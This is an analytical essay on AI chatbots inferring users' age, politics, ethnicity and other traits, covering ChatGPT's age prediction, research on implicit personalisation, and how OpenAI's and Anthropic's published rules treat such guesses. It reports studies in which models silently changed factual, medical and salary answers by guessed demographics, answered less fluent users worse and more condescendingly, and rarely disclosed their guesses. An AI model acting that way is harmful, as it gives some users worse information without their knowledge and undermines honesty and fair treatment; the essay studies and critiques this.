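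OpenAI has a better reason than a lender does for keeping the weights secret. If teenagers knew that asking about homework on weekday evenings marked them as minors, some would use a second account for homework. Adults who might have benefited from knowing the weights can show a passport instead. This reasoning fails for an adult who cannot or will not verify her age. She cannot find out what made her seem like a minor, so she doesn't know what to change.

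### Giving up more privacy to correct a mistake

Many users dislike what makes the appeal strong. The system guesses age from ordinary behaviour, but an adult who wants to correct the guess must give a picture of her face or a copy of her passport to a company she did not choose. TechRadar quotes one user who would rather cancel his subscription than send a selfie. Altman admitted that asking for identity documents is a "privacy compromise for adults" but thought it worthwhile.

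OpenAI never sees the images, and deleting them within a week limits the damage a leak could do. Some people will still reasonably refuse to provide them. Someone who has used ChatGPT to discuss an abusive husband or an illness may not want any company to hold a document with her name on it in connection with that account. The restrictions on sensitive subjects may also affect her most. She must either submit the document or accept the restrictions, so the argument that mistakes are easy to reverse does not apply to her.

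A, the harm of restricting an adult, should therefore include the burden of appealing. The easier and less intrusive the appeal, the less harm each mistake does, and the weaker the evidence needed to justify a restriction. A company that counted only the two minutes a selfie takes would set its threshold too low, because it would ignore the adults who stay in the teenage version to avoid sending one.

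But the alternatives also have drawbacks. If OpenAI asked every adult for a document, 900 million people would have to give up some privacy instead of the few million whom the system gets wrong. If it accepted whatever date of birth people typed, adults wouldn't have to prove anything, but it would miss every teenager who lies. A card payment would be a less invasive proof, as the subscriber in November suggested, although a teenager may be using a parent's card. *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (2026) describes another option, in which a person verifies her age once on her own device, which then sends websites only a flag such as "over 18". That would remove much of the objection if enough services accepted it.

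The insult of being treated as a child is harder to remove. It may amount to disrespect in Eidelson's sense, because the teenage version is built on the assumption that its user needs help to choose well, which is often true of a fifteen-year-old. The adults who are wrongly restricted are also unlikely to be a random sample. In Zaman and Garimella's model, contemporary interests counted as a sign of youth. A similar pattern in ChatGPT's age prediction would mostly affect people such as students, teachers who prepare lessons for teenagers, and parents who help with homework. OpenAI could check this among the adults who appeal, since it learns their real ages, but the check would miss those who give up.

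### Other services and the law on protecting minors

Biometric Update's *For ChatGPT, OpenAI rolls out age inference system similar to YouTube's* compares ChatGPT's system to YouTube's, which infers age from how people use the site. Roblox, Substack and Reddit also use Persona to check ages. An adult who uses several of these services may have to prove her age to each one.

American law has given companies a reason not to find out how old their users are. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires a parent's consent before a service collects personal data from a child under 13, but only if the service is aimed at children or has "actual knowledge" that the user is under 13. A company that never works out its users' ages can say it had no such knowledge. Some state laws try to prevent this by treating wilful disregard of a user's age as knowledge.

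*Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* tested what chatbots do when a child reveals her age. In December 2025 and January 2026, the researchers ran 1,050 experiments on ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity, all of which bar children under 13 or require a parent's consent. When a message stated the child's age, birthday or school year, the chatbots correctly identified her as under 13 at least 93% of the time, but none blocked her. After six indirect hints, such as a favourite television programme, they were right 42% of the time, and in only one of 15 attempts when the imaginary child was eleven.

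The researchers did not log in, so they did not test OpenAI's age prediction, which works on accounts, but their results are still relevant to it. The topics of a conversation are weak evidence of age for older children, who are most likely to pass for teenagers or adults, so a system that relies on such evidence will miss many of them or restrict many adults. The case is much easier when a child states her age, because a chatbot that responds to "I am 9 years old" is acting on what she told it, not on an inference she could not have anticipated.

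COPPA does not require a separate version for users aged 13 to 17, so most of what OpenAI does for teenagers goes beyond what the law requires. In the EU, an adult placed in the teenage version could ask for the age category that OpenAI has recorded for her. She would probably struggle to show that being unable to discuss some subjects with ChatGPT affects her seriously enough for Article 22 of the GDPR to apply. If she could not show this, she would have to rely on the appeal that OpenAI chose to offer.

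Minimum-age laws make mistakes more serious for both users and companies. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* reports that Meta blocked more than 750,000 accounts in Australia that it attributed to people under 16. An adult blocked by mistake loses her whole account until she proves her age, so a company should want stronger evidence before it blocks her than before it tones down her role play. But the company also risks penalties for missing minors, which gives it a reason to block anyone whose age it doubts and leave adults to produce their documents.

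## Chatbots that change their answers on a guess about who is asking

OpenAI emails adults when it moves them to the teenage version of ChatGPT, so they at least know that it has guessed their age. During an ordinary conversation, a chatbot can also guess that a user is elderly, poor or conservative and change its answers accordingly, and nobody tells the user. Researchers call this implicit personalisation.

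### Two steps the user never sees

*IP-Dialog* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) divides personalization into two steps. The model first infers traits relevant to the current question from what the user has said before, then uses them to shape its answer. For example, if a user who has mentioned her grandchildren asks how to get fit, the model might infer that she is over sixty and suggest swimming instead of sprinting.

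The model converts the conversation into long lists of numbers, called activations, and calculates its next word from them. The activations can carry a guess about the user, such as that she is probably over sixty. That guess can change the answer without the model ever mentioning it or its effect.

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, looked for such guesses in three small, openly available models. They simulated users who asked about foods, drinks, hobbies and character traits stereotypically associated with a particular group. They used a probe, a simple classifier, to identify the user's group from patterns in the model's activations. In Google's Gemma model, the probe classed the user as Asian in 98.8% of conversations about stereotypically Asian topics and in 7.4% of those about neutral topics. But when users asked directly about their own race,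 gender, age or class, the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of answers.

The guess sometimes appeared in answers to less direct questions. After a conversation on stereotypically Asian topics, a request for a story about "my culture" led Meta's Llama model to write about Korean street food and K-pop. Users could not always prevent a wrong guess by saying who they were. When they stated their gender and then discussed hobbies associated with another one, the probe showed Llama representing them as the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time.

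A probe can show that a model's activations contain a guess about the user, but that guess might not affect the answer. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wu and Le, 2026) tested whether it does. Five small models were given pairs of conversations on the same topics and then asked for five films. One conversation in each pair contained hints about the user, such as a Kwanzaa celebration or playground games. Hints that the user was Black or a child changed the recommendations of all five models. Hints that the user was white changed none, perhaps because the models' default answers already suited a white user. Where the films changed most, larger changes usually accompanied larger shifts in the activations.

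Yan and Wu's team could often reduce the effect by removing the relevant part of the model's activations while it was answering. Telling the model to ignore demographics worked no better, and occasionally made the recommendations more stereotyped. A user who types "don't make assumptions about me" therefore can't be sure it will help.

### What ChatGPT told a Republican and a Democrat

Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, tested whether ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, would infer a user's politics from a few opinions. They invented three users. The first put gun rights before gun control, wanted abortion to be illegal, opposed diversity programmes and worried about vaccination. The second held the opposite views, and the third gave none. Neither of the first two mentioned a party.

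The researchers conveyed these opinions through custom instructions, a text box that ChatGPT reads before every conversation, and through ChatGPT's memory. Repeating the statements ten times saved nothing to memory, so they discussed each subject at length until ChatGPT saved a note. For two of the conservative user's views, they had to tell it explicitly to remember them. They then asked eight questions in new chats and compared the topics, reasoning and wording of the answers.

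With custom instructions, the conservative user who asked how to improve America got suggestions to secure the border, limit terms in Congress and support local school choice. The suggestions for the liberal user included more funding for public schools, automatic voter registration and clean energy. With memory, both answers suggested better education, but the conservative's stressed national history and values, while the liberal's stressed affordable college. Answers about the effects of climate change and recent scientific developments hardly differed.

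ChatGPT's answers also vary by chance, and the researchers asked most questions only once in each condition. On a measure of shared vocabulary that runs from 0 to 1, the two sets of answers for the conservative user scored 0.23. The answers from memory for the conservative and liberal users scored 0.24, so word overlap shows no effect of politics. The recommendations are better evidence, because they leaned in the expected political direction on several questions. ChatGPT suggested border security when the conservative user asked how to improve America and again when he asked how to improve the world, though he had said nothing about immigration.

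Both users had volunteered their opinions, but they had not anticipated that the chatbot would infer other opinions from them. Many people who oppose abortion also favour immigration, and they would get suggestions that fit a party's views instead of their own. But a question about improving a country has no single correct answer, and some users would presumably welcome suggestions they agree with.

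### Different answers to the same factual question

Giving users different answers to the same question about a symptom or a legal right is much harder to defend. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) took 8,011 real conversations between chatbots and 1,396 people whose age, gender and ethnicity they knew. They placed each conversation before the same set of questions, designed so that the answers should not depend on who was asking, and a doctor checked the medical ones. They then compared the answers of two openly available models, Llama 3 and Qwen3, across groups of users.

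| Question | How the answers differed |
|---|---|
| Should I seek medical help for this symptom? | Less often yes for older users; more often yes for most non-white users than for white users |
| Am I eligible for this government benefit? | Less often yes for women and non-binary users than for men |
| What should my starting salary be? | Lower for older and non-white users; higher for women than for men in Llama 3 |
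| Do I have this legal right? | More often in the user's favour for women in Llama 3 and for Black users in Qwen3 |

The differences were often small. The largest average gap in salary between ethnic groups or genders was just over $400. In some subjects, the models' answers for women and men, or for Black and white users, differed detectably on more than half of the questions, compared with about 5% expected by chance. But the researchers chose the medical and legal questions on which each model was least certain, so answers to a typical question would probably vary less.

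It is also unclear what the models were responding to. Many of the users had been asked to discuss their values or something controversial, so the more conservative answers that older users got to factual questions about politics may reflect opinions they had just expressed rather than a guess about their age. Some users may also have stated their age or gender. The cause matters for explaining the result, but it matters much less for the older user with a worrying symptom, who needs the same advice either way.

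Education and fluency can affect answers too. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), the experiment put a short biography of the user before multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. When the biography described someone with less education or weaker English, the models made more mistakes, withheld information more often and were more condescending. These models are now old, and the biographies stated the traits, so the experiment tested only the second step of implicit personalisation, adapting the answer to the user. However, the first step, inferring the trait, is easy for weak English because it shows in every message.

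### How often the guesses are right

Accurate guesses about users would make many adaptations more useful, though they would not justify giving an older woman worse medical advice. *PERSONAMEM-V2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could pick up preferences that simulated users revealed only in passing, for example in an email they wanted polished. The models had to choose which of four reasonable answers suited the user, or write a suitable answer themselves. The leading OpenAI models of 2025 got 37% to 48% right, while choosing at random among the four would score 25%.

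| Type of preference | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Fits a stereotype of the user's group | 48.9% |
| Neutral | 41.6% |
| Goes against the stereotype | 33.0% |
| Changed over time | 35.4% |
| Belongs to someone else, not the user | 17.5% |

The first three rows suggest that the models relied partly on what people like the user tend to want, so they did worst with users who differed from their group. The last row covers cases such as a user pasting in a friend's message, where the models often mistook the friend's tastes for the user's. Current models may do better, and training helps. Jiang and colleagues trained a much smaller model to keep its own notes on each user, and it reached 55%.

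Peng and colleagues found better performance. They tested models on 12 kinds of trait, such as age, income and health, and ten tasks that depended on them. GPT-4o gave the expected answer to 77% of yes-or-no questions about what the user should do and 67% of those about what the user would do, where guessing would score 50%. Both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better than the human participants. But a model had written the conversations and revised them until each contained a detectable clue to a trait. Real users do not revise their messages to include such clues.

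In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) had a model extract users' traits from real and synthetic conversations, then asked people to accept each trait, reject it or mark it as uncertain. The share of traits that people rejected or doubted was 22 percentage points higher for real conversations than for synthetic ones. In over half of the uncertain cases, the model had generalised from too little, for instance by concluding that someone was learning French because she had asked for one translation. In another 16%, it had mistaken details of the task for facts about the user, for instance by concluding from a fictional cover letter that a user had five years of marketing experience.

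The models also used too many of the traits they had extracted. When people were shown a new question and a list of the user's traits, they said that about 20% of the traits should affect the answer, while the models selected 40% to 60%. One small model marked a user's creativity as relevant to a simple factual question. Even when the researchers supplied only the traits that people had judged relevant, people rated 54.6% of the personalised answers as no better than generic ones.

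The judges in this study were hired annotators who had not taken part in the conversations. They could tell whether the evidence supported a trait, but a user might know that she was learning French even if the evidence didn't show it. Monteiro and her colleagues asked users about their own chats and found them mostly curious, but neither study shows how a user would feel after discovering that a wrong guess had changed months of answers.

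A system that stores its guesses can make the problem worse. In *The Personalization Mirage* (2026), GPT-5.5 started with three facts about a simulated user and had accumulated about 125 inferred traits after eight rounds. It rarely removed any, partly because the instructions told the models to keep earlier traits, but a smaller OpenAI model with the same instructions ended with only 15.

A suitable answer is also weak evidence that the model guessed correctly who was asking. *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026) found that models that take spoken input gave children more suitable answers than they did without information about the speaker's age. But they gave adults less suitable answers, because they had shifted towards answers fit for a child regardless of who was speaking. Anyone who tested only children would have wrongly concluded that the models could tell they were children.

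### Five days with a personalised adviser

Most of these experiments measured the chatbots' answers, not their effects on the people who read them. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 992 people to one of three versions of a chatbot, with which they discussed their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version had no information from earlier sessions, one received summaries of them, and one received a profile based on a long questionnaire that all participants had filled in beforehand.

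As the days passed, people in all three groups felt closer to the chatbot and thought it more competent and useful, to much the same extent. Personalisation did not make them more likely to accept impossible suggestions or to regret what they had shared. The rate at which people disclosed personal details grew faster when the chatbot remembered earlier sessions, but these people didn't describe their conversations as more intimate.

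After the first session, people in both personalised groups were less inclined to follow the chatbot's advice. The researchers suggest that a chatbot that seems to know someone too early may feel presumptuous. This could explain the result in the group with questionnaire profiles, but the memory group's chatbot had nothing to remember yet. Both chatbots had the same instructions on how to personalise, and the researchers acknowledge that those instructions may have caused the difference.

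The results are mildly reassuring about personalisation that uses what people have disclosed. They do not extend to guesses, because the researchers told the chatbots to use the information provided and not to speculate further. Someone who has written on a form that she is divorced can see why the chatbot mentions it, but if the chatbot had only guessed, she might wonder why its advice was so pessimistic about marriage. The study also did not compare the quality of the advice that different kinds of people received.

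### What users gain and lose

The main benefit of guessing is that users don't have to explain themselves every time. Jiang and colleagues point out that most people treat chatbots as tools and rarely state their preferences. In one profile, their small model recorded that a user had a mild pollen allergy and avoided grassy places in spring. An assistant with that note could suggest a walk by a river without first asking about the user's health.

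Guesses can also help a chatbot fit its explanations to the person asking. If someone asks what a variable is, she is probably new to programming, and an answer full of jargon would be useless to her. Beginners often don't say that they are beginners, because they don't always know which details matter.

The benefit could be greatest for people at risk. A user who asks about giving away her possessions, then about how long a prescription lasts, might be planning to move abroad or to kill herself. An assistant that notices the second possibility can ask how she is. But Peng and colleagues found that models struggled to identify risks to users and did well at tailoring arguments to persuade them, so assistants may become good at selling things to vulnerable people before they are good at protecting them.

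Some people are harmed more than others. To use Neplenbroek and colleagues' example, a man who likes designing clothes may get answers meant for a woman, while a man with conventional hobbies notices nothing. If models also give worse information to people who write poor English, this affects many of the people who have the fewest other places to ask.

Users also have little chance to object, because each sees only one answer. A rejected loan applicant at least knows that something went wrong, but the older user whom a model does not send to a doctor sees a calm, plausible reply. Kearney and colleagues needed thousands of conversations to detect the differences they found. The older user could repeat her question in a new chat, but the answer might differ for reasons unrelated to her, as ChatGPT's changing selection of news in Karadal and Keküllüoğlu's study illustrates. Asking the model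 what it has assumed is also unlikely to help, because the models that Neplenbroek and colleagues tested rarely named their guess. These researchers conclude that users should know when a model has inferred their identity and be able to control whether it uses the inference.

### Adapting style and adapting content

One way to keep most of the benefits is to let guesses affect the style of an answer but not its content. Style includes length, vocabulary, tone and examples, while content is the facts, options, warnings and recommendations. If a chatbot mistakes a biology teacher for a pupil and explains photosynthesis with a simple analogy, she may be mildly annoyed, but she can see what has happened and ask for more detail. If it leaves out a medical treatment because it guesses that she could not afford it, she may never learn that the treatment exists.

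| Guess | What the assistant does | What happens if the guess is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| She is a beginner | Defines the technical terms | She skips a few sentences |
| She is a beginner | Leaves out the advanced option | She may never hear of it |
| She may be suicidal | Adds the number of a crisis line | She sees a number she doesn't need |
| She is conservative | Suggests only conservative policies | She may take one side's priorities for the general view |

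As the crisis line shows, changing an answer can be safe if the change only adds something, because the user can ignore a warning she doesn't need. Omitting a warning takes away her chance to respond to it. Still, an assistant that offered a crisis line after every sad remark would be tiresome and sometimes insulting.

A change of style can also do harm. People reasonably resent a condescending tone, and in writing tasks the style is what the user wants help with. *Lost in Translation* (2026) found that when users wrote poor English, models mostly kept their own grammar correct but tended to match the prompts' organisation and range of vocabulary. Someone who asks for help with a job application because she writes English badly may therefore get a weaker letter than a fluent applicant would. Simplifying an explanation can also change its content if the assistant drops an exception that matters.

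Sometimes the right answer depends on the person. The right dose of a medicine for a child may be wrong for an adult, so an assistant that ignored age would answer badly. But a wrong guess about age could be dangerous, and the assistant could ask instead. It could also give both doses and say whom each is for, so that the user could find the right one without revealing her age. This reason for adapting does not apply to the questions in Kearney and colleagues' experiment, whose answers were supposed to be the same for everyone.

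Karadal and Keküllüoğlu propose that chatbots should not personalise answers when people ask for information. This would cover the questions about the symptom and the government benefit, but it is less clear how it would apply to the question about improving America, which has hundreds of defensible answers. ChatGPT has to choose among them even for a user it knows nothing about, and its answers to the user who stated no opinions were closer to those it gave the liberal user than to those it gave the conservative. Its answers would therefore still be slanted if it stopped guessing who was asking. ChatGPT could offer everyone ideas from across the political spectrum, or tell the conservative user that it had chosen ideas to match his views and let him ask for the others.

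## What AI developers' published rules say about guessing at users

Karadal and Keküllüoğlu proposed their rule from outside the companies that make chatbots, but those companies also publish rules. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, and Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, does the same for Claude. Both tell the model to work out what people want from incomplete requests, which requires guessing, but they also warn against some guesses about who those people are.

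OpenAI changes its rules often. Its *Model Release Notes* (2026) list revisions in September, October and December 2025 and in August 2026. A larger revision followed on 29 October 2026. According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which republishes the company's announcements, this revision added guidance on memory and personalisation and dropped most of the detailed rules on style. The October 2025 version illustrated its rules on guessing with short examples, some of them from style rules that OpenAI may since have dropped.

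### Guessing what someone wants and guessing what she is like

In one example from the 2025 version, a user asks who is on the roster of the Giants, a name shared by several sports teams. The model could ask which team she means or, if its memory records that she is a San Francisco fan, answer for that team. In another example, a user on a video call asks for dinner recipes while wearing traditional clothes. OpenAI wanted the model to ask which cuisines she liked, and called it "presumptuous and potentially offensive" to choose recipes based on the culture her clothes suggested.

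A model that guesses which Giants a user means is inferring her intention, while one that guesses her culture before suggesting recipes is inferring a trait. The model can't answer the question about the Giants until it settles on a team, but it can suggest recipes without knowing anyone's culture. Mistakes about intentions are also easier to correct. A user who gets the wrong roster will notice at once and say which team she meant, but a wrong guess about her culture could affect the answers she gets for months without her noticing.

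The two kinds of guess still overlap, because the model used a trait (being a San Francisco fan) to work out the user's intention. The example doesn't specify whether the user had said she was a fan or ChatGPT had concluded it, as it did with the user who asked for bands like Nirvana.

| What the user does | What the model might guess | What OpenAI wanted it to do |
|---|---|---|
| Asks about colleges in Rochester | She means the city in New York | Answer for New York and mention that there are other Rochesters |
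| Asks on video how to use a chainsaw | She has never used one | Tell her it is assuming this, and recommend professional guidance |
| Asks for recipes while wearing traditional clothes | Her culture | Ask which cuisines or ingredients she prefers |
| Wants to resign tomorrow, after saying she is saving for a home | She may regret resigning | Remind her of the goal before drafting the letter |
| Says she has lost her job and can't pay her rent, then asks where to buy a rope | She may be suicidal | Express concern and suggest a crisis line |

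In the chainsaw example, the model states its guess about the person in its reply, so someone who has used chainsaws for twenty years can correct it in a sentence.

### Which rules a guess can override

OpenAI gives each rule one of five levels of authority. Nobody can override a root rule in a conversation, and only OpenAI can override a system rule. Developers who build products on the model can override the next level, and users the one after that, but only with an explicit instruction. Guidelines are the weakest level, and implicit signs such as "contextual cues, background knowledge, or user history" can also override them.

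Under OpenAI's rules, personalisation in ChatGPT should never override a rule that ranks above a guideline. OpenAI encourages, but does not require, other companies that use its models to do the same. The protected rules include those on honesty, objectivity and flattery. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that such defaults "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes", and that a user who wants a different factual stance should have to ask for it.

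Several of the behaviors that researchers have found would violate these rules. The conservative user in Karadal and Keküllüoğlu's experiment had listed his opinions but had not asked for one-sided suggestions, so ChatGPT should have described other significant views. Under a root rule on fairness, the model should ignore irrelevant details and not show preference based on demographic traits when it helps people make decisions. Under another rule, the facts in an answer "should not differ based on how the user's question is phrased". An older user who gets worse advice about a symptom could complain under either rule, whether the model had guessed her age or was reacting to how she wrote.

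The rules against guessing itself are much weaker. The rules on stating assumptions, unprompted personal remarks and condescension were all guidelines in the 2025 version, so implicit signs could override them. This is somewhat circular, because a model bases its guesses on the same kinds of sign. If a user has asked for Korean recipes every week for a year, the model can reasonably suggest another without checking. But a model could also wrongly treat a single question about kimchi as permission.

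The traditional clothes example also belonged to a rule about personal comments. A model that chose the same recipes without mentioning the clothes would arguably have kept to the rule, but the user would be worse off because she would not know why she was getting those recipes.

### Telling users about a guess

The 2025 version had no rule about inferences that users could not have foreseen. The closest was part of the honesty rule, under which the model should be forthright about its knowledge and actions, especially "anything a reasonable user might find surprising or consequential". If a model guesses from a woman's spelling that she is poor and therefore leaves out an expensive treatment, she would surely find that surprising and consequential, so on a natural reading the model should tell her.

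Another rule covers instructions the user can't see. If a developer has told the model to use only metric units and a user asks for a distance in miles, the model should say it can't answer in miles. It must not apply an instruction without saying so if that would mislead the user, unless the instruction is marked as confidential. This rule applies to instructions the model has received, not to guesses it has made.

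One of OpenAI's root rules may even work against disclosure. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and OpenAI treats this hidden text as privileged information that the model must not reveal. If the model wrote there that the user was probably elderly, and she asked what it had assumed about her, a strict reading of the rule would put secrecy above honesty. OpenAI may show users a summary of the reasoning, and the model could state its assumption without repeating the hidden text. But the conflict remains, and OpenAI could easily fix it by exempting conclusions about the user from the secrecy rule.

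Often there may be no written guess to disclose, and the models that Neplenbroek and her colleagues tested almost never stated their guesses when asked. A duty to disclose guesses has little effect if the model cannot report them.

### Privacy and persuasion

OpenAI's rule on privacy mostly protects people the user asks about. For instance, the model may give out the mayor's office number but not her personal one. Other rules protect what the user has told the model, for example by stopping it from sending the user's social security number to a suspicious website. None of these rules limits what the model may conclude about the user. If it infers that a user is pregnant and adjusts the recipes it suggests, no information has left the conversation, so the privacy rules do not apply.

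The rules on persuasion are stricter. OpenAI's models may not produce content designed to manipulate the political views of a particular person or demographic group. In one example, a 41-year-old father of two daughters says which candidate he favours and asks the model to change his mind. OpenAI wanted the model to give the general arguments for the other candidate and point out issues that might interest a parent, but not to tailor its arguments to him specifically. This limit applies even though he volunteered the details and asked to be persuaded. OpenAI's reason is that otherwise anyone could get tailored propaganda by pretending to be the person they wanted to influence.

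The model could therefore use information about a voter to choose topics but not arguments. This distinction is useful but small in practice, because choosing which issues a voter thinks about already influences him.

### Writing one answer for everyone who might be asking

Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should treat a user as an adult unless something suggests otherwise, and should adjust its answers if there are explicit or implicit signs that the user is a minor. But it should not make unfounded assumptions about age from indirect or inconclusive information. Implicit signs are hard to tell from indirect ones. A mention of tomorrow's spelling test, for example, might be either, because the user could be a teacher.

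OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) describes the opposite approach for ChatGPT, where accounts default to the teenage version when the company is unsure of a user's age. The difference may exist partly because Anthropic requires users of its own Claude app to be adults, while ChatGPT admits teenagers.

Anthropic also suggests that Claude can avoid some guesses by imagining the full range of people who might plausibly send a message and working out which response would be best for all of them. If 30 of every 1,000 people who send the question about the rope are in danger (an invented figure), the other 970 lose very little when the model offers a crisis line and does not name a shop, because anyone can find out where to buy rope. Justifying that answer doesn't require assuming that this particular woman is suicidal, and she probably isn't.

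OpenAI used similar reasoning in an example about the tooth fairy. When someone asks whether she is real, the model should reply that some people believe in her and some don't, an answer that suits both a curious adult and a parent with a child listening.

This method works best when the model has little information about the user. The more it has stored, the fewer people could plausibly have sent the message. If the stored information shows that the woman asking about rope is a climbing instructor who was recently in hospital, the model's answer rests on a guess about her rather than on the thousand people who might have asked the same thing.

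Under the constitution's test for manipulation, something has probably gone wrong if Claude is influencing someone in a way that it would not be comfortable disclosing. Anthropic wrote this about persuasion, but it also fits inferences that users could not anticipate. An assistant could comfortably tell a user that it had defined a term because she seemed new to programming, but it would be much harder to tell her that it had left out a treatment because her spelling suggested that she was poor.

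### When care for a user conflicts with the rule against assumptions

The authority levels settle the most serious conflicts. A root rule requires the model to respond supportively when the context strongly suggests a credible risk to someone's life, even if the user has not mentioned suicide, and this rule outranks any guideline against personal remarks. The model should also avoid diagnosing the user or "pretending to know what the user is going through", so it can act on a possible risk without stating a conclusion about them.

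Milder cases are harder. OpenAI approved of reminding the woman who wants to resign that she is saving for a home, but disapproved of telling a student who asks for help with algebra that the television in the background might be distracting. Both remarks are unrequested and meant to help, and both rules were guidelines, so the rules' levels do not explain the difference. The reason may be that the woman had told the model about her goal, while the student had not mentioned the television or any trouble concentrating.

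If that is the reason, it does little to justify acting on guesses. Suppose the woman had never said she was in debt, but the model had inferred it from a year of her questions about overdrafts. Warning her about resigning would be considerate under one guideline but presumptuous under the other. Anthropic's constitution leaves much the same problem to Claude's judgement, because it asks Claude both to care about people's long-term wellbeing and to respect their right to make their own decisions.

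The model could avoid most of this conflict by giving a general warning, such as that people often arrange another source of income before they resign. This would help a user in debt without harming one who isn't.

### How well models follow the rules

These documents describe intended behaviour. OpenAI says it usually writes its rules for where it expects its models to be within about three months. It says models may fall short because training can lag behind a revision, teach the wrong behaviour by accident, and never cover every situation. OpenAI also says the document describes the model and not the whole product, which includes separate features such as memory and monitoring. A user who reads that the model should not make presumptuous guesses therefore can't rule out that ChatGPT is estimating her age from the times of day she uses it.

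In March 2026 OpenAI released a set of tests that covers as many of its rules as possible with a small number of examples. OpenAI reports these overall results:

| Model | Share of tests in which it complied |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

The newer models did better, partly because OpenAI judged the older ones by rules it wrote after training them. GPT-4o, which leaned towards users' politics in Karadal and Keküllüoğlu's experiment, had the lowest score, so current models may lean less. But the scores are averages over every kind of rule, from refusing dangerous requests to formatting, and do not measure how often a model makes unwarranted guesses about its users. They also predate the October 2026 guidance on personalisation.

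A test that marks one answer at a time could miss the problem. Suppose a model tells 70 of 100 younger users to see a doctor about a symptom but only 60 of 100 older users with the same symptom, and a doctor could defend either answer. Every answer would pass, yet the model would be treating older users worse. To catch this, a tester has to compare answers across many users, as Kearney and her colleagues did.

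## What the cases share, where they differ, and what an assistant should check first

OpenAI and Anthropic want their models to serve the people who use them, but lenders and insurers do not promise to serve their applicants. The table compares the main cases on this point and five others.

| Case | Whom the action serves | How sensitive the trait is | Can anyone check the inference now? | Does the subject learn of it? | Can the subject answer? | Is the effect reversible? |
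|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samaritans Radar | The subject, if it works | High | Only by asking her | No | No | No, once a follower has read the alert |
| American loan scored on shopping hours | The lender | Moderate | No | Yes, after a refusal | Only to correct the record | Partly, if she applies again |
| Credit scores in American car insurance | The insurer, and drivers with good scores | Moderate | No | In many states | In many states, after events such as divorce | Only for later premiums |
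| Austrian phone contract | The phone company | Moderate | No | Yes, but a proper explanation took years | Yes, under the GDPR | Yes, if she gets the contract |
| ChatGPT's saved notes | The user, and advertisers if she allows it | Low to high | Usually, by asking her | Only if she looks | Yes, by deleting the note | Mostly |
| ChatGPT's age prediction | The user, if she is a teenager | Moderate | Yes | Yes, by email | Yes, by proving her age | Mostly |
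| Implicit personalisation | The user, if the guess is right | Low to high | Usually, by asking her | No | Only if she notices | Rarely |

Good intentions are not enough to justify acting on an inference that people could not anticipate. Samaritans Radar and OpenAI's age prediction were both meant to protect people, but only age prediction lets them dispute what it infers about them.

The last row is the strangest. An American lender is free to pursue its own interests but must give a refused applicant its main reasons, whereas an assistant that works for its user can change its answers based on a guess without telling her.

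### Dealing at arm's length and acting for someone

A woman who applies for a loan knows that the lender's interests differ from hers, so she can decide what to volunteer and compare its offer with others. She describes her debts to an assistant to get help with them, and the help gets worse if she holds back. From the same guess that she is short of money, a lender may charge her more, while an assistant may point out a cheaper product.

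This gives an assistant more justification than a lender has for drawing inferences about her, because it can hardly help her without them, but less justification for using them on anyone else's behalf.

The legal scholar Jack Balkin develops this second point into a theory in *Information Fiduciaries in the Digital Age* (2014). A fiduciary holds something valuable for another person and must manage it in that person's interest, as a trustee does with money. Balkin argues that the valuable thing can be information. Doctors, lawyers and accountants learn their clients' secrets to help them, and may not use those secrets against them. A company at arm's length has no such duty unless it accepts one in a contract, which it usually writes itself and can change.

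Balkin (2015) argues that professionals owe the duty because they encourage trust from clients who lack their skills and cannot monitor their work. Online companies keep their operations secret and likewise invite trust from users who cannot monitor them. Balkin concludes that many of these companies should have similar duties, though perhaps more limited ones than a doctor's. In *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020), he adds that the duties should "run with the data", so that they also bind anyone who receives it.

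The theory would be easy to evade if it covered only what clients had stated. Suppose an accountant works out from a client's receipts that she is having an affair. He should not sell that conclusion, just as he should not sell the receipts. Mainz could accept this, because the duty limits only what the accountant does with his conclusion.

The duty is also a reply to companies that claim free expression protection, as a credit agency might for its score. Balkin argues that a person's lawyer generally has no constitutional right to reveal what he knows about her, even though a stranger may have one.

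### Following her wishes or protecting her interests

In *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2022), Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog distinguish two versions of what loyalty would require in practice. One is following a person's instructions, as a lawyer does for her client even when she thinks the instructions are mistaken. The other is protecting a person's interests, which is why the trustee of a teenage orphan may refuse to buy him a sports car.

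They mostly favour the second version for technology companies. Internet users rarely understand the services they use well enough to give useful instructions, and companies can design their screens to obtain almost any consent they want. A company bound by this duty could not process data or design its products in ways that conflict with users' best interests, even if users clicked "I agree". For example, a map service could not send a driver on a longer route to please an advertiser.

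Richards and Hartzog admit that their duty of loyalty is partly paternalistic and may treat capable adults as helpless. They think every duty of loyalty has this feature. To limit the paternalism, they confine the duty to what a user has entrusted to the service. A dating app should look after a user's interests in the relationships she forms through it, but it should not remind her to brush her teeth. A wellness app could do that, but should say little about whom she dates.

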